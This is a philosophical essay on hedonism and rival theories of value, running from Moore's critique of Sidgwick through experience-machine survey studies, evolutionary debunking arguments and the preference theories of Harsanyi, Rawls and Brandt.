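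Punishment seems to favour Moore. He thinks a wicked man's state of mind is bad and his pain is bad, but that his suffering for his wickedness can make the situation less bad. Suppose that his wickedness is worth −10, his pain −4 and the combination +6. The total is −8, which is still bad but better than the −10 if he goes unpunished. If the punishment were so harsh that his pain was worth −9, the total would be −13, and it would have been better not to punish him. On this account his pain remains bad, so we can regret it while thinking that he deserved it. If his pain had itself become good, we would have no reason to regret it. People who reject retribution will not accept the +6.

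If relations can change a thing's value, hedonists could say that only pleasure has ultimate value and that we can't learn what it is worth in ordinary life by considering it in isolation. But Bentham and Sidgwick wanted to measure how much good there is by adding up pleasure, and this would no longer work because the same amount of pleasure would be worth 1 in one place and 10 in another.

### A criterion of the good or the only good

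Sidgwick's other argument was that people praise knowledge, beauty and other ideal goods roughly in proportion to the happiness these produce. Moore doubts this, and points out in *Hedonism* that Sidgwick's examples tend to show only that people will not call something good unless it brings more pleasure than pain.

Moore says that even if the proportion holds and people's judgments are correct, this would show only that pleasure is a good criterion of right action, not that it is the only good. The greatest quantity of pleasure may generally come with the greatest quantity of other goods "under actual conditions".

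For example, suppose a town is choosing among three plans, ignoring organic unities. The plans would produce 1, 2 and 3 units of pleasure, and 2, 4 and 6 units of other goods such as friendship and knowledge. Ranking them by pleasure gives the right order, though pleasure is only a third of the good in each. Then someone proposes a fourth plan, which is to give everyone a drug that produces 4 units of pleasure and none of the other goods. This plan ranks first by pleasure, but its total is only 4, compared with 9 for the best of the original plans. Ranking by pleasure was reliable only while the plans with more pleasure also had more of the other goods.

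A hedonist might say that such a close match between pleasure and other apparent goods would be a strange coincidence, and that it is simpler to suppose that pleasure is the only good. Moore admits that the match might seem strange, but says we would have to accept it, even without an explanation, if we could see on reflection that pleasure was not the only good. He did not need to insist on this, because there is an ordinary explanation. People enjoy friendship and learning, so they tend to get more pleasure when they have more of them. This would produce a rough match, which is all Sidgwick claimed.

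Moore at first thought that pleasure and his other goods went together closely enough for practical purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he claimed in *Principia* that we should follow the same moral rules whether we accept hedonism or his own theory of the good. By 1912 he doubted that pleasure and these other goods always go together.

### A heaven of low pleasures

In his last argument, Moore distinguishes how pleasant a state is from how much pleasure it leads to. Sidgwick could claim that people's praise corresponds to pleasure only by counting all the later consequences. When people judge states apart from their consequences, Moore says, they often think a less pleasant one better than a more pleasant one. His example is what people considered the lowest kinds of sexual enjoyment, which they commonly thought positively bad even though these may be the most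 pleasant states we ever experience.

Moore imagines that the refined pleasures we have now are the best means to a future heaven where nobody contemplates beauty or loves anyone, but everyone gets the greatest possible pleasure from "a perpetual indulgence in bestiality". He says Sidgwick would have to agree that this, if attainable, would be "a heaven indeed" and that people should devote all their efforts to reaching it. Moore thinks this conclusion is plainly false.

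Much of the example's effect comes from sexual disgust, and a reader with different attitudes might not share Moore's verdict. We can remove the disgust by supposing instead that the inhabitants lie in warm baths that are intensely pleasant and never become boring. This heaven does not seem vile, but it is still far from obvious that we should give up friendship and music for ever to get there.

Sidgwick could reply that our reluctance comes from experience. People who give themselves up to one pleasure usually end up bored or ill and neglect everyone around them, and we may find it hard to ignore this even when told to. Moore anticipates this reply but does not refute it. However, Sidgwick had appealed to common sense to support hedonism, and Moore is right that common sense seems to be against Sidgwick about what is good as an end. Sidgwick therefore has to explain its judgments away.

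### Love and beauty

Moore's own answer, in *The Ideal*, is that by far the most valuable things we know are "the pleasures of human intercourse and the enjoyment of beautiful objects". He thinks this is so obvious that it risks sounding like a platitude. But he also holds that these goods are what justify every public and private duty, and he thinks people have generally overlooked this.

Both goods are organic unities. Enjoying Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, for instance, requires being aware of its beautiful qualities and feeling an emotion that suits them. The emotion would be worth little in someone who heard no notes. Hearing all the notes would not be enough either if the person didn't notice how they form melodies and harmonies. The same emotion directed at something ugly may even make a person's state of mind bad.

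Moore thinks a true belief that the beautiful thing exists adds further value, so he ranks the enjoyment of a real landscape above that of an equally beautiful painted one. Knowledge is therefore an important part of the greatest goods, although he thinks it has little or no value by itself. He regards freedom as merely a means. He agrees with Sidgwick that neither knowledge nor freedom is worth much alone, but he does not infer that their value must lie in pleasure.

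Love of another person needs the same ingredients, but its object is good as well as beautiful. We admire the person's qualities of mind, including their love of beauty and of other people, and the way these qualities show in their looks, words and actions. Moore calls the "love of love" the most valuable good we know. After finishing the book, Moore found that the philosopher Franz Brentano also considered the love of good and beautiful things an important kind of good, though Brentano did not accept organic unities.

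Moore's list of goods is narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he gives no separate value to making beautiful things or to achieving anything. In his account of love, lovers admire each other but need not help each other or do anything together. His account also seems to imply that we should love a stranger more than an old friend if the stranger has the same good qualities to a slightly higher degree. These are serious faults in his account of love, but his case against hedonism does not depend on that account. Someone could add achievement and loyalty to the list and still agree that pleasure is not the only good.

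### Why pain is worse than pleasure is good

Moore sorts the greatest evils into three classes: the enjoyment or admiration of what is evil or ugly, as in cruelty; the hatred of what is good or beautiful, as in envy; and pain.

Bentham holds that even a cruel man's pleasure is, considered alone, a good. Moore disagrees, and thinks that the more the man enjoys his victim's pain, the worse his state of mind is. A hedonist may say that we are really objecting to the victim's pain. Moore answers in *The Ideal* that the cruelty seems just as odious if the victim is imaginary, and that it gets worse as the enjoyment increases even if the pain stays the same.

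Moore holds that the mere consciousness of intense pain can be a great evil by itself, whereas the mere consciousness of intense pleasure is at most a slight good. All other great evils, and all great goods, are complex. He also thinks that pleasure adds much more to a good whole than it would be worth alone, while pain adds no more than its own badness to a bad whole and may even improve the whole, as it does in deserved punishment.

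On Sidgwick's scale, equal amounts of pain and pleasure cancel out. If Moore is right, a life made up of equal amounts of both would be bad on the whole, unless the pleasures were part of better things such as love. Moore admits that ethics would be simpler if pain were exactly as bad as pleasure is good, but he sees no reason to assume this symmetry.

### Moore's answer on the common standard

Moore gives much the same answer to Sidgwick's challenge to find a common standard for comparing different goods. He says that philosophy's business is not to seek "unity" and "system" at the expense of truth. If we find on reflection that there are several ultimate goods, we should not deny this just because a single good would be easier to work with.

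This is a good reply to someone who treats the simplicity of hedonism as evidence that it is true. But Sidgwick also wanted to know how to choose, and Moore offers little help with that. He ranks love above the enjoyment of beauty, and both above everything else, but otherwise tells us only to consider each whole carefully and judge how good it is.

Organic unities make such judgments harder. We cannot set a fixed value for beauty relative to friendship, because the value each adds depends on what it is combined with. Moore thought that in daily life people should follow general rules, such as keeping promises, instead of working out the value of each act. Such rules reduce the need for a standard, but a city choosing between a laboratory and a concert hall has no such rule to follow. Moore accepted that many of his judgments would seem arbitrary, and he offered them more to illustrate his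 method than to give the correct answers.

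## How hedonists have answered Moore

Moore's two empty worlds persuaded few people, even among philosophers who also rejected hedonism. J. M. E. McTaggart, who had taught Moore at Cambridge, held that only conscious beings and their states have ultimate value. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), asks readers to imagine a universe with no minds in it, and expects them to find nothing there that is good in itself. Sidgwick largely won this point, and later philosophers have mostly argued about which conscious lives are good.

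Ross therefore puts people in both worlds and supposes that the worlds contain equal amounts of pleasure, but that the people in one are virtuous and those in the other are vicious. He thinks the virtuous world is clearly better, whereas a hedonist has to call them equally good. The hedonist then has to explain why we still prefer the virtuous world. He can't answer that vicious people make one another miserable, because Ross has fixed the total amount of pleasure.

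### Smart on sadism and contentment

The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart offered an explanation of this kind in *An Outline of a System of Utilitarian Ethics* (1961). He imagines a universe whose only inhabitant is a sadist, delighted by his false belief that other people are in agony. Moore had said that cruelty is just as odious when the victim is imaginary, but Smart thinks this universe is better than one with no conscious being in it, since the sadist is happy and can harm nobody. He suggests that we recoil from the case because real sadists do harm and we have therefore learned to dislike their state of mind for itself.

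We would probably dislike malice if Smart were right about what is good, because the dislike helps protect us from cruel people. But we would also dislike malice if it were bad in itself. Smart's explanation shows that a hedonist can make sense of our reaction, but it gives us no reason to think the reaction is mistaken.

Smart is less sure what to say about pleasures that are harmless but empty. In the 1950s the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats, which then pressed a lever for hours to stimulate themselves. Smart imagines people doing the same with a switch. A man at the switch might be contented, in the sense of having few unsatisfied desires, and enjoying himself, yet Smart hesitates to call him happy. He thinks that when we call someone happy, we say that he is contented and enjoying himself, and also express a favourable attitude to being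 like that ourselves. Most of us don't want to spend our lives at the switch, so we don't call the man happy.

He also argues that the pleasures of poetry usually lead to more pleasure later, for the reader and others, than those of a trivial game. A follower of Bentham and a believer in higher pleasures would therefore recommend much the same activities. They would disagree in practice only if something like the electrodes became safe and cheap.

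Smart's remarks on the word "happy" do not settle the case of the man at the switch, which is the kind of case Moore raised with his heaven of low pleasures. If the man has more pleasure than anyone else, hedonism implies that his life is the best, whether or not we would want to join him. If our reluctance counts against his life, something besides pleasure matters. Smart could accept this because he thought ultimate moral principles express attitudes, and his own attitudes might differ a little from Bentham's. A hedonist who thinks it *true* that only pleasure is good has to say that the man is missing nothing.

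### The experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick illustrated the question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with an imaginary machine that can give a person any experience she wants. She would think and feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Every two years she would come out briefly to choose her next experiences. Other people could plug in too, so she would not need to stay out to look after them.

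Nozick expects most of us to refuse. He suggests that we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, we want contact with something beyond a world made by people. In a later version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes, the choice is for the rest of one's life, and friendly beings from another galaxy run the machines.

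Nozick's machine resembles Moore's case of a person who spends eternity enjoying scenery and companions that do not exist. But Moore kept the enjoyment the same and asked which universe was better, whereas Nozick imagines a machine that offers more pleasure than ordinary life and asks what we would choose. If people refuse the machine, they seem to care about reality enough to give up pleasure for it. But habits, fears and obligations that have nothing to do with what is ultimately good can also influence a choice.

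Philosophers have mostly used the machine against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure makes a life go well for the person living it. For several decades, many of them thought it decisively refuted that view.

### People who are already in the machine

In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested asking people whether they would *leave* an experience machine. Felipe De Brigard put this question to American undergraduates and published the results in 2010. According to *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), the students imagined learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and decided whether to unplug. In one version their real life was in a maximum-security prison, in another they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and in a third they were told nothing about their real life. Each version had 24 respondents.

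*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) reports that 87% of De Brigard's participants preferred the machine to a real life in prison, and 50% preferred it to a real life in Monaco. A little under half chose to stay in the machine when they were told nothing about their real life. When they were told that it was not at all like the life they knew, 59% chose to stay.

De Brigard explained these answers by *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. People want to stay where they think or imagine they already are, whether that is reality or the machine. If he is right, the refusals Nozick expected may show only that we dislike abandoning the life we have.

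His results are less favourable to hedonism than they look. The often-quoted figure that only 13% chose reality comes from the prison version, where leaving the machine also meant misery. In the other versions, as Rowland points out, any status quo bias favoured the machine, yet about half the students were willing to give up everything familiar for a real life, sometimes one they knew nothing about. That would be surprising if they cared only about pleasure and habit, though some may have been curious. The groups were also small, and with 24 students, a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure from about 30% to 70%.

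Basil Smith objected in 2011 that De Brigard's students also had to imagine giving up everyone they knew. Someone may want to keep her friends without being biased towards whatever is familiar. Smith's own surveys suggested that the prospect of losing these people accounted for part of the apparent bias.

### Weijers's comparison of versions

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to remove the distractions one at a time. He gave first-year marketing and philosophy students in New Zealand one of seven versions of the case each. In Nozick's original version, 66 of 79 students chose reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that ignored the terms of the case, such as a worry that the machine might break down.

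In the version Weijers thought least biased, students read about a stranger called Boris who, without knowing it, has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences have been in the machine. The students had to say whether the machine or reality would be better for Boris himself, ignoring his family and friends. About 55% of 77 students chose the machine.

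In his later summary, Weijers estimates that removing irrelevant details raised support for the machine by about 16 percentage points. He estimates that support rose by another 12 when people chose for a stranger, and by another 12 when that stranger had lived partly in the machine and partly in reality. He concludes that the least biased version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter.

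Rowland thinks the students who chose the machine may not have been hedonists. Boris's life in the machine would be far more enjoyable than his real one, so a person could value contact with reality and still think the extra pleasure outweighs it. Suppose the machine offers 100 units of pleasure, while real life offers 40 and contact with reality is worth another 20. Someone who accepts these values will choose the machine by 100 to 60, even though she rejects hedonism.

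Rowland therefore rewrote the case so that both lives would be equally happy, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. This time 73 of them, or 90%, said that Boris should choose reality. Hedonism implies that the choice makes no difference, but the survey did not offer that answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this omission a serious mistake. Rowland had anticipated the complaint and asked people to explain their answers. Only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference, and most said something about reality mattering in itself.

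The Encyclopedia's other objection is harder to answer. Even someone who thinks hedonism is probably true should choose reality if she loses no pleasure by doing so, in case she is wrong. This "freebie problem" means that Rowland's survey cannot show how much people value reality, or even whether most of them firmly believe that it has value. Nozick's version could do that, since people had to give up pleasure to choose reality, but so many other things also affected their answers.

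Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer add that a real life usually does some good in the world and a simulated one does not, so we may prefer the real one for moral reasons and mistake this preference for a judgment about what benefits Boris. This is a fair point about Boris's case, but it helps a hedonist less against Moore, who asked what is good as an end, not only what is good for one person. To answer Moore, a hedonist has to say that the real life is better only because of the pleasure it brings to other people.

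### Friends, and pleasure without a story

Weijers also tested how much people's relationships affect their answers. In a survey of 140 people in the United States, 42% said the best thing for them would be to accept a place in an improved version of Nozick's machine. When he told a different group of 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into separate machines, 68% accepted. In both versions, the machine would supply convincing and even improved copies of the people they loved.

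Weijers thinks the result counts against the claim that reality itself matters a great deal, but it does not clearly support hedonism. If people wanted only the *experience* of friendship, copies of their friends would be enough, and it should hardly matter where the real ones had gone. Many people seem to have stayed out of the machine for the sake of their real friends, and to have found little reason to stay out once those friends were gone. Moore would have predicted roughly this, since he placed love above every other good.

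Another survey used a case close to Moore's heaven. K. Inglis (2021) described a machine that produces a constant heroin-like bliss with no simulated world, and asked students at a university in China whether we should want to bring about a future in which every sentient being is plugged into it. Only 5.3% said yes. As with Moore's example, people may have found the idea disgusting, or assumed despite the description that such a life would become boring.

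De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks that psychological factors such as status quo bias and risk aversion could explain why people refuse the machine. He also points to virtual environments like Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. But the people they meet there are usually real, and two who become friends are not deceived about having a friend. These users show that a good life need not take place in physical surroundings, but it may still have to contain real friendships.

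### What surveys can tell us about value

A survey cannot show directly that reality is good, however many people prefer it, because something may be desired without being desirable, as Moore himself objected to Mill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the experience machine argument as an inference to the best explanation. If thoughtful people continue to value reality for its own sake, perhaps the simplest explanation is that it is valuable.

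Surveys can weaken this inference by showing that people's answers depend on things that ought not to matter. This is true of philosophers too. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had imagined the case incorrectly in some way, compared with 39% of other people. It is no longer justified to say, as many textbooks did, that nearly everyone rejects the machine and that this refutes hedonism.

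But the surveys do not support hedonism either. In Weijers's least biased version, life in the machine was much more enjoyable and students were asked explicitly what was best for Boris, yet about 45% chose reality. A hedonist has to say that all of these students were mistaken and explain why so many were.

### Feldman: pleasure as an attitude

Fred Feldman, in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), tried instead to show that a hedonist could accept the popular verdict. He argues that the pleasure that matters is an attitude, being pleased *about* something, rather than a sensation. A retired man may be pleased that his house is quiet without having any special feeling. On this view Moore's isolated pleasure is impossible, because pleasure must be about something.

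The attitude theory does not by itself deal with the machine, whose users are pleased about novels they think they have written. Nor does it deal with Shelly Kagan's 1994 case of a businessman who is delighted by what he believes is the love of his family and the respect of his colleagues, but they are all deceiving him for their own gain. Feldman suggests that a hedonist could adjust the value of each pleasure for truth, so that pleasure in something real is worth more than equal pleasure in an illusion. If a false pleasure counts for a tenth as much as a true one, 80 units of pleasure are worth 80 to a man whose family loves him and 8 to the deceived businessman.

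The obvious objection is that truth now affects the value of a life without affecting how much pleasure it contains, which hedonists had denied was possible. Feldman can reply that truth has no value alone. A man who knows the truth but takes no pleasure in it gets no value from it, because truth only changes how much a pleasure is worth. This reply separates Feldman from someone who lists knowledge as a separate good, but hardly from Moore, who also valued knowledge mainly as part of a larger whole. Feldman still calls his view hedonism, but he has given up Sidgwick's claim that two equally pleasant lives must be equally good.

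### Crisp: why we value achievement

In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Roger Crisp (2006) defends a more traditional hedonism. He blames the decline of hedonism on Nozick's experience machine and on an older complaint that hedonism is a philosophy for swine. Against theories like Feldman's, he holds that enjoyable experiences share a distinctive feeling.

Crisp himself had strengthened the complaint about swine in a 1997 book on Mill. He imagines a soul choosing between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster, which feels only mild pleasure but will live as long as the soul likes. If Haydn enjoys 1,000 units of pleasure in each of his 77 years and the oyster enjoys one unit a year, the oyster's total overtakes his after 77,000 years. Few people would choose the oyster's life even then. A hedonist could say that Haydn's life is so much more enjoyable that no amount of the oyster's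 pleasure could equal it. But that would mean pleasures do not stand in definite ratios, as Sidgwick's sums of pleasure require them to.

According to Fletcher's reconstruction in *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution* (2007), Crisp answers Nozick by arguing that evolution explains why we value accomplishment and authenticity (being in touch with reality and not deceived), and that this casts some doubt on whether they have value of their own. For example, a group that admired skilled hunters would probably have eaten better than one that did not, and people who hated being deceived would have been harder to cheat. Valuing these things for themselves would also have been useful, since someone who hunts only for the meat may give up too soon.

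Crisp's explanation improves on Sidgwick's appeal to what people ordinarily praise, because it also explains why people still value such goods when they produce no happiness. But usefulness explains our attitude to pleasure just as well, since animals that did not care about enjoyment or suffering would not have survived long either. Crisp therefore needs to explain why a history of usefulness would cast doubt on the value of achievement but not on the value of pleasure.

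### Street's dilemma

An *evolutionary debunking argument* is meant to undermine a belief by showing that natural selection would have given it to us whether or not it was true. The best-known example in ethics is Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), which argues against realism, the view that some things are good or bad independently of all our attitudes towards them. Sidgwick and Moore were both realists in roughly this sense.

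Street begins by claiming that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Almost everywhere, people think they have a reason to do what helps them survive, believe they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and want to return favours. A creature with the opposite values would endanger itself and attack its young. Street thinks we inherited basic tendencies, which chimpanzees may share, rather than opinions such as "one ought to return favours", and that our reflective judgments grew out of those tendencies. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel called upon to kill other males' offspring, and our considered morality would be different too. She admits that the details are speculative.

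Street then asks realists how this influence is related to the truth about value. If they say there is no relation, trusting our values would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. We might arrive, but only by luck. Careful reflection would not help, since we can test a value judgment only against other value judgments, and selection has influenced those as well.

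Realists could instead say that selection favoured people who could recognise what is truly valuable. Street replies that this is a scientific hypothesis and that a better one exists. A person who feels that she ought to help those who help her will tend to get more help in future, so the feeling spreads whether or not she really ought to help them. The feeling works like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove. Street's explanation is simpler because it does not need independent truths about value, and it also explains why we have these particular values and not others.

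The argument does not apply to every belief that evolution has influenced. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) contrast beliefs about value with arithmetic. Someone who saw seven wolves go into a cave and five come out would be in danger if she thought the cave was empty. A correct sum helps her because it is correct, but a false belief about value may serve her just as well as a true one.

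### De Lazari-Radek and Singer's revival of Sidgwick

Street concluded that we should give up realism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer wanted to use the argument more selectively. Schultz, reviewing their 2014 book *The Point of View of the Universe* under the same title, says that it may be the most significant defence of act utilitarianism since the nineteenth century. They defend Sidgwick on almost every point, including his hedonism, but they also try to solve a problem that he could not. Sidgwick thought it equally rational for each of us to pursue our own greatest good and to pursue everyone's, and he found no way to decide between them when they conflict.

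De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that evolution discredits the belief that we should favour ourselves and those close to us, but not the belief that a distant stranger's good matters as much as our own. We would expect natural selection to make people care about themselves, their relatives and others who might return a favour, but not to produce this impartial belief, since people who act on it will usually leave fewer descendants. The two philosophers suggest that we recognise its truth through reason, much as we recognise truths of mathematics.

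Crisp (2016), in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, objects that pure self-interest is no more vulnerable to this argument than impartial benevolence. Natural selection favours care for relatives. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane suggested as much when he joked that he would die for two brothers or eight cousins, but a consistent egoist would not die for any number of them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer concede that evolution would not produce a pure egoist, but they point out that staying alive and well usually helps a person have and raise children, while making sacrifices for strangers usually does not. They call their argument "persuasive but not decisive".

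Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only whose good we should promote. Someone who thinks that knowledge and friendship are good in themselves can be just as impartial as a hedonist, and want everyone to have them. Guy Kahane added in 2014 that the principle that everyone's well-being matters equally gives no guidance until we know what well-being is, and that natural selection has presumably influenced our beliefs about that too. The belief that pain is bad looks like one of the clearest examples.

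### Does the argument spare pleasure?

A hedonist can begin by separating the belief that a thing is worth having from the belief that a feeling is worth having. Natural selection has influenced what we enjoy, as Spencer argued, and if we had been vultures we would have enjoyed rotten meat. But whatever we had evolved to enjoy, the enjoyment would have seemed worth having while we felt it, so on this view pleasure's goodness does not come from evolution.

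Street considers a similar reply about pain and thinks it fails. She asks whether a sensation counts as pain only if the creature having it is unreflectively moved to get rid of it. If not, a drug might make a patient thoroughly enjoy his pain, and it is hard to believe he would still have a reason to stop it. If so, the badness of his pain depends on his reaction to it, which conflicts with the realist claim that value does not depend on our attitudes.

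The first of these options is awkward for anyone who, like Crisp, identifies pleasure or pain by how it feels, unless he can explain why nobody could be indifferent to such a feeling. The second causes Sidgwick much less trouble, because his definition already says that a pleasure must seem desirable to the person who has it. He could agree that a toothache is bad only because the sufferer feels it as something to be rid of. But he must deny that its badness depends on anyone's *opinion* of such feelings. If a Stoic with a terrible toothache sincerely says that it is not an evil, a hedonist can reply that he is wrong.

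This makes hedonism compatible with a slightly weaker realism, but it does not explain how we know that the Stoic is wrong. Neil Sinhababu thinks we know it by introspection. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, he compares the ways people form moral beliefs and asks how reliable each is. He argues that introspection is reliable about what our experiences are like, and that we learn from it that pleasure is good in the same way we learn that the experience of a sound has a certain volume. Most of our other moral beliefs, he argues, come from processes that lead people to contradict one another, so a large share of those beliefs must be false, and we should not trust the processes. If the goodness of pleasure is the only moral belief that survives, we have reason to believe that pleasure is good and no comparable reason to believe that anything else is.

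The weak point in Sinhababu's argument is the comparison with volume. A woman can know by introspection that a sound seems loud to her, and that is all there is to its loudness in her experience. She can also know that a pleasure seems worth having, but whether it *is* worth having is a further question, at least if Moore was right that "good" does not just mean "pleasant". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related objection. If goodness is something more than the pleasant feeling, direct acquaintance with the feeling does not explain how we could be acquainted with its goodness. If goodness is just the feeling, Sinhababu is relying on the claim that the two are identical, as water is H₂O, and introspection alone cannot establish that.

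The other half of his argument is also open to doubt. People disagree a great deal about abortion and property but very little about whether it is good to have friends, so widespread moral disagreement does not make every moral belief equally suspect. And even if we could not know that anything besides pleasure is good, other things might still be good.

Hedonists who borrow Street's argument need it to discredit our belief in the value of truth and friendship without also discrediting the belief that pleasure is good whatever anyone thinks of it. If it discredits both, they might follow Street and say that what is good for people depends on their attitudes. But most people, on reflection, want more from life than pleasure, so on that view hedonism would be false for most of them.

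## Desire and preference theories since the 1950s

If what is good for people depends on their attitudes, the natural measure of it is how far they get what they want, rather than how pleased they feel. Economists were using this measure, for different reasons, long before Street wrote. Utilitarians who followed them revived the definition of good that Sidgwick had found in Hobbes, and had to deal with the problems Sidgwick had found in it.

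### From pleasure to choice

In 1871 the economist W. S. Jevons explained people's purchases by the pleasure they expected from them. According to Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, economists turned away from this kind of explanation after Vilfredo Pareto, and especially after John Hicks's work in 1939, and came to explain behaviour by *preferences*, meaning how a person ranks the possible outcomes. One reason was that preferences are easier to observe than pleasure. A grocer can see that a customer chooses tea over coffee, but not how much she enjoys the tea. Economists also wanted to stop relying on the doctrine that people seek only pleasure.

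A single choice shows which of two things a person prefers, but not by how much. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a way to get more from choices by adding risk. Suppose a woman prefers a concert to a film, and a film to an evening at home. We set her utility for the concert at 1 and for home at 0, and offer her either the film for certain or a chance of the concert, with home if she loses. If she does not mind which she gets when the chance is 70%, her utility for the film is

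0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

From the 1950s, the Hungarian-born economist John Harsanyi built a version of utilitarianism on numerical utilities. He identified the good of society with the average of its members' utilities, and thought that the risks people take show what matters to them. For example, someone who risks his life to escape a country that bars him from university must want an education very much.

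The method does not show whether one person wants something more than another. Giving everyone's favourite evening a value of 1 would not mean that they all care about their evenings equally. Harsanyi accepted that we have to judge how strongly different people want things, often with too little information, so preferences are no longer easier to observe than pleasures once we need to add them up across people.

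He also had philosophical reasons for preferring this approach. We want to be loved and to succeed, not merely to believe that we are loved and successful. Parents make sacrifices for their children's happiness, not for the pleasure of having helped. Pleasure often depends on an earlier desire, as when a supporter enjoys her team's victory only because she wanted the team to win. The parent and supporter examples count against psychological hedonism, which Sidgwick had already rejected. Only the point about love and success affects Sidgwick's own view, and Nozick made the same point with his experience machine.

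### Harsanyi's "true" preferences

Harsanyi's principle of *preference autonomy* is that, in deciding what is good or bad for a person, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted an essay in which he states this principle. Their collection, *Utilitarianism and beyond*, is mostly critical of utilitarianism.

People sometimes want things that harm them. Harsanyi imagines a man with pneumonia who asks for medicine B, not knowing that only medicine A will cure him. Harsanyi therefore distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which appear in behaviour, from his *true* preferences, which he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". For Harsanyi, only true preferences count towards the good of society.

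This deals easily with Ron, who wants to get well but is mistaken about how. But it gives up much of the advantage of observing choices, since nobody can observe what a person would choose if he knew everything. Harsanyi admits that informed preferences are "theoretical constructs". He also sets aside preferences he considers spurious, such as a compulsive hand-washer's wish to wash again, or a taste that someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable.

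Harsanyi's condition about a person's state of mind does more than correct mistakes of fact. A man may be calm, well informed and good at reasoning, and still want to spend his life as Sidgwick's contented pig. If "rational choice" means only choosing effective means to whatever he wants, his preference counts as a true one and the pig's life is good for him. If it also means wanting things worth wanting, Harsanyi can reject the preference, but only by a standard that does not come from the man's wants. Sidgwick faced the same alternatives and appealed to reason.

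Moore's open question applies here too, because Harsanyi makes a claim about meaning. He says we can make sense of the statement that something a person wants is bad for him only by taking it to mean that the thing conflicts with his preferences "at some deeper level". But we seem to understand someone who says that the pig's life is bad for a person even though it suits his deepest preferences. Harsanyi complained that Moore could not prove that people ought to seek the states of mind he thought valuable. But preference autonomy is also a claim about what is good, and observing people's choices does not prove it either.

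### Preferences that do not count

Harsanyi also excludes antisocial preferences, such as those from sadism, envy or malice, even when they are true preferences in his sense. He argues that utilitarian duties rest on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality has no claim on us.

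This answer is attractive, but it does not come from anyone's preferences. If a well-informed sadist wants his neighbour to suffer, preference autonomy implies that the suffering is good *for the sadist*. To leave that good out of the total, Harsanyi has to judge some wants by a moral standard. Smart, who stayed closer to Bentham, counted the sadist's pleasure and condemned it for its bad effects. Harsanyi knew his rule was incomplete. He mentions the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who wanted to count only "legitimate" interests but gave no clear test of legitimacy, and says a satisfactory theory of this would be a major step forward.

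Desires without malice can raise the same difficulty. Sen and Williams imagine a man who does not want to read a certain book, but wants even more strongly for a certain woman not to read it. He may sincerely believe it would corrupt her. Most of us think that what she reads is her own business, however strongly he feels, and this view requires some idea of what people have a right to decide for themselves.

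### Rawls and Brandt: desires after reflection

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls applied the definition he took from Sidgwick to a whole plan of life. For Rawls, a person's good is the plan he would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts. Rawls added principles of rational planning, such as preferring a plan that achieves all of another plan's aims and at least one more. He judged whether a society is just by how it distributes things useful for almost any plan, such as liberties and income, rather than by how much of this good its members achieve.

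Rawls also suggested that people usually enjoy using their abilities more as an activity becomes more complex, so few informed people would choose a pig's life. But he admitted there could be exceptions. He imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in parks and lawns, and concluded that if this is the man's nature, his good is to count grass.

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, adds that the man knows he could make important discoveries in applied mathematics instead. He also imagines someone whose informed preference is to cause as much pain as he can without being caught. Parfit says that if we think these lives are not best for the people who live them, we have admitted that fulfilling an informed preference can be bad for someone. He concludes that we cannot then save the theory by pointing out that real people do not have such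 preferences.

A defender of informed desire can answer that these examples confuse how a life affects other people with how good it is for the person living it. The mathematician's discoveries would benefit other people, and the torturer harms them, so we may condemn both lives without thinking that either man has missed something good for himself. The example of Sidgwick's pig avoids this confusion, since he harms nobody and need not have had any great discoveries to make, yet many people think he has wasted his own life.

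In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires called "cognitive psychotherapy". A person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind the relevant facts, and a desire is rational if it survives this process. For example, a man who avoids all dogs because one bit him when he was four would probably lose his aversion if he often reflected on how few dogs bite. This would show that the aversion depended on a poor sample of dogs. Brandt adds to Rawls's account a psychological process that doesn't need a therapist to guide it with opinions about what is good.

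Picturing facts vividly can also weaken desires that rest on no mistake. A woman who loves oysters might lose her taste for them if she pictured their digestive systems before every meal, but she was not wrong to enjoy them. Brandt could exclude such facts as irrelevant only with some account of which facts ought to affect what we want.

He had an answer to Moore, because he recommended "what survives this test" as a clearer replacement for the vague word "good" and did not claim that the word already meant this. Moore's argument does not refute a recommendation, but we can still ask whether to accept this one, and someone who pities the contented pig has a reason not to.

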